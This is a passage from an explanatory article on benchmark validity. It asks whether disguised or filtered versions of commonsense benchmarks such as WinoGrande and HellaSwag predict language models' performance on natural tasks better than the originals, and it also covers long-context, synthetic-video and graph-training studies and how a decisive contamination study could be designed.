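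The eight tasks, which the researchers call downstream tasks, require a model to infer something unstated. In some, the model must identify what a character wrongly believes, what a speaker feels, or whether a remark is really a request. Others involve sarcasm, the implications and assumptions of a sentence, the timing of events in a dialogue, and whether a story is physically possible. The table shows each version's average rank correlation with the eight tasks.

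| Benchmark | Revision | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Paraphrased (WinoWhat) | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| Physical IQA | Paraphrased (Physical IQA-RUP) | 0.373 to 0.379 for both versions | |
| HellaSwag | Filtered (GoldenSwag) | 0.340 | 0.335 |
| Social IQA | Filtered | 0.279 | 0.282 |

Three of the four revisions made practically no difference to how well scores predicted performance on natural tasks, as we'd expect, since they left the models in nearly the same order. WinoWhat changed the order, and its scores were worse predictors. Its rank correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original, WinoGrande, which was the clearest difference between any original and its revision.

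WinoWhat was a worse predictor than WinoGrande, which suggests that memorised answers had not badly distorted the WinoGrande ranking. If they had, paraphrasing should have improved the prediction. The result doesn't explain why WinoWhat did worse. The paraphrases may have introduced difficulties that affect some models more than others, or they may have pushed scores closer to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, giving chance more influence on the ranking.

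Even the original benchmarks predicted performance on most of the tasks poorly. A model's rank among the 23 models differed by about six places on average between a benchmark and a task, compared with 7.7 places if the rankings had been unrelated. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically shared at most one model. Correlations were high mainly for false beliefs and for the physically possible stories (TRIP), and some were negative for sentence implications.

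Gevers and Daelemans also checked whether the benchmarks were just measuring general ability. They used three other tests as controls, covering grammar, graduate-level science, and mathematics and logic. After controlling for these, model size and model family, they found no statistically significant partial correlations. This is weak evidence that there is no relationship, because 23 models from six families are little data for an analysis with so many controls. The estimate for HellaSwag and TRIP was still large.

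Their other check was more practical. They fitted a formula to five of the families, used it to predict the scores of the sixth, and repeated this until each family had had its turn. The measure of success was

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{sum of squared differences from the average}}$$

$R^2$ is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. With only model size and the control tests, it was about −0.28 for accuracy on false beliefs and 0.04 on TRIP. Adding commonsense scores raised these to 0.48 and 0.45. The higher figures are the best results from several combinations of scores, so they may be a little high, but the improvement is large. Predictions for sentence assumptions improved modestly. For feelings and sarcasm, every formula did worse than guessing the average.

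This design can answer the question about disguise almost exactly, because the formulas used the original scores, the revised scores or both. The revised scores were not consistently better predictors than the originals, and using both rarely improved on the better of the two. But the combined revised score mixes paraphrased benchmarks with filtered ones, so only half of it is a disguised score.

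The study has other limits. Its newest models date from 2024, the largest has 72 billion parameters, and some are much older and weaker. The researchers scored every task by comparing the probabilities each model gave the available answers, so no model could reason before answering. Some task sets are also very small. The set about feelings has only 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 9 points, and no benchmark could predict such noisy scores well.

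Most importantly, the eight tasks are themselves tests. They are closer to ordinary conversation than WinoGrande is, but they still consist of short questions with fixed answers, and nobody's work depends on them. The researchers leave the study of results in actual applications to future work. GeneBench's comparison with SWE-bench came closer to real work, but it included only 11 models.

### Artificial tasks in other fields

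An artificial test can miss large differences in how well models handle long documents. Researchers often test whether a model can use a long text by hiding a fact in it and asking the model to find it. HELMET, a benchmark from 2025, adds more realistic tasks, such as summarising long documents and answering questions about them. *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of test on three variants of Llama-3-8B that keep track of word positions in different ways. The table shows their scores on texts of about 64,000 tokens.

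| Variant | Finding a hidden fact | Summarising | Questions about documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (RoPE) | 99.7 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Hard clipping | 99.3 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| Soft clipping (CoPE) | 99.7 | 30.9 | 15.1 |

All three variants found the fact nearly every time, though one was far better than the others at summarising. Li and colleagues conclude that artificial tasks are poor proxies for real ones, but their figures suggest a narrower conclusion, that this task was too easy. A test that all the variants pass, whether artificial or natural, can't predict how they will differ on other tasks. On two harder artificial tasks at the same length, soft clipping came first, the standard variant second and hard clipping third, the same order as for summarising. Three variants of one small model are too few to settle the matter.

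Results from synthetic video are more encouraging. *SYNCR* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used simulators to produce videos in which the exact position and speed of every object were known. Its questions require a model to combine several videos, for example to put shuffled clips in order. Across 17 open models, average scores on these questions had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with scores on two tasks that use real footage. After allowing for model size, the correlations were still 0.78 and 0.87.

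Ghazanfari and colleagues warn that general skill with video could produce these correlations, so they don't prove that the test isolates the ability to reason across videos. Adjusting for model size removes only part of the effect of general skill, because models of the same size can differ greatly in it. Some exceptions to the correlations would also matter to a buyer. For example, InternVL3.5 38B came second on the synthetic videos but joint eighth on one of the real-footage tasks. The comparison with real footage did not include GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model on the synthetic test.

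These correlations also depend on nobody having trained for the artificial test. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models on artificial problems about networks, such as finding the shortest path between two points, then tested the models on eight tasks it treats as more realistic, including general-knowledge questions, ordering the steps of an everyday activity, and Blocksworld.

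One training recipe raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the artificial problems from 23% to 94%, but its average score on eight other tasks fell from 45.3% to 40.7%. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 36.5% on those eight tasks because they average the relative change in each score. That average is dominated by one Blocksworld task, where the score rose fivefold, from 7.4% to 37.0%. A second recipe produced almost the same score on the artificial problems, 93%, but an average of 46.0% on the other tasks.

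Any disguised test could become worse at predicting performance on natural tasks once its disguise becomes popular, even if it ranks existing models correctly. For example, a benchmark written in nonsense words might predict performance on office work quite well this year but badly next year, after developers have trained their models on such text.

### What a decisive study would need

A study could settle the question for one kind of work by giving the same models four sets of problems. For the accounts department, these might be a published arithmetic benchmark, a disguised version of it, unpublished problems of the same kind in ordinary wording, and a sample of the department's actual jobs. People who use the finished work should judge it without knowing which model produced it, as the maintainers did in METR's study. The jobs must also be new to the models, or contamination will affect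 performance on the jobs as well as the test scores.

The main analysis would then be a regression:

$$N_m=\beta_0+\beta_1O_m+\beta_2D_m+\beta_3G_m+\varepsilon_m$$

Here $N_m$ is model $m$'s result on the natural tasks, $O_m$ and $D_m$ are its original and disguised scores, $G_m$ is its score on unrelated tests of general ability, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the part of $N_m$ that the formula doesn't explain. If the disguised score adds information that the other scores lack, $\beta_2$ will differ from zero and the formula will predict better with $D_m$ than without it. Evaluators should check this on model families that they didn't use to fit the formula, as Gevers and Daelemans did.

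The hardest requirement to meet is having enough models. A study needs about 30 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a partial correlation of 0.3. Models from one family tend to resemble each other, so the real numbers would be higher. Many of the models should also be close in ability, like those a buyer chooses between.

Testing this requires knowing which models are contaminated, and for commercial models that usually isn't known. Researchers could create contamination by training one copy of an open model on the published problems and another on unrelated text. If both copies do equally well on the natural tasks, any gap between their benchmark scores is inflation. A good disguise would close that gap without changing the ranking of the uncontaminated models. Researchers would also need to vary how many models are contaminated,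 because a disguise can only add noise if none are, and the same is nearly true if all have gained equally from contamination.

The unpublished problems in ordinary wording would test an alternative to disguise. Like the disguised version, they prevent a model from using memorised answers, but they don't make it cope with strange words. If they predict the department's results better than the disguised benchmark does, evaluators would do better to spend their money on writing new problems than on disguising old ones.
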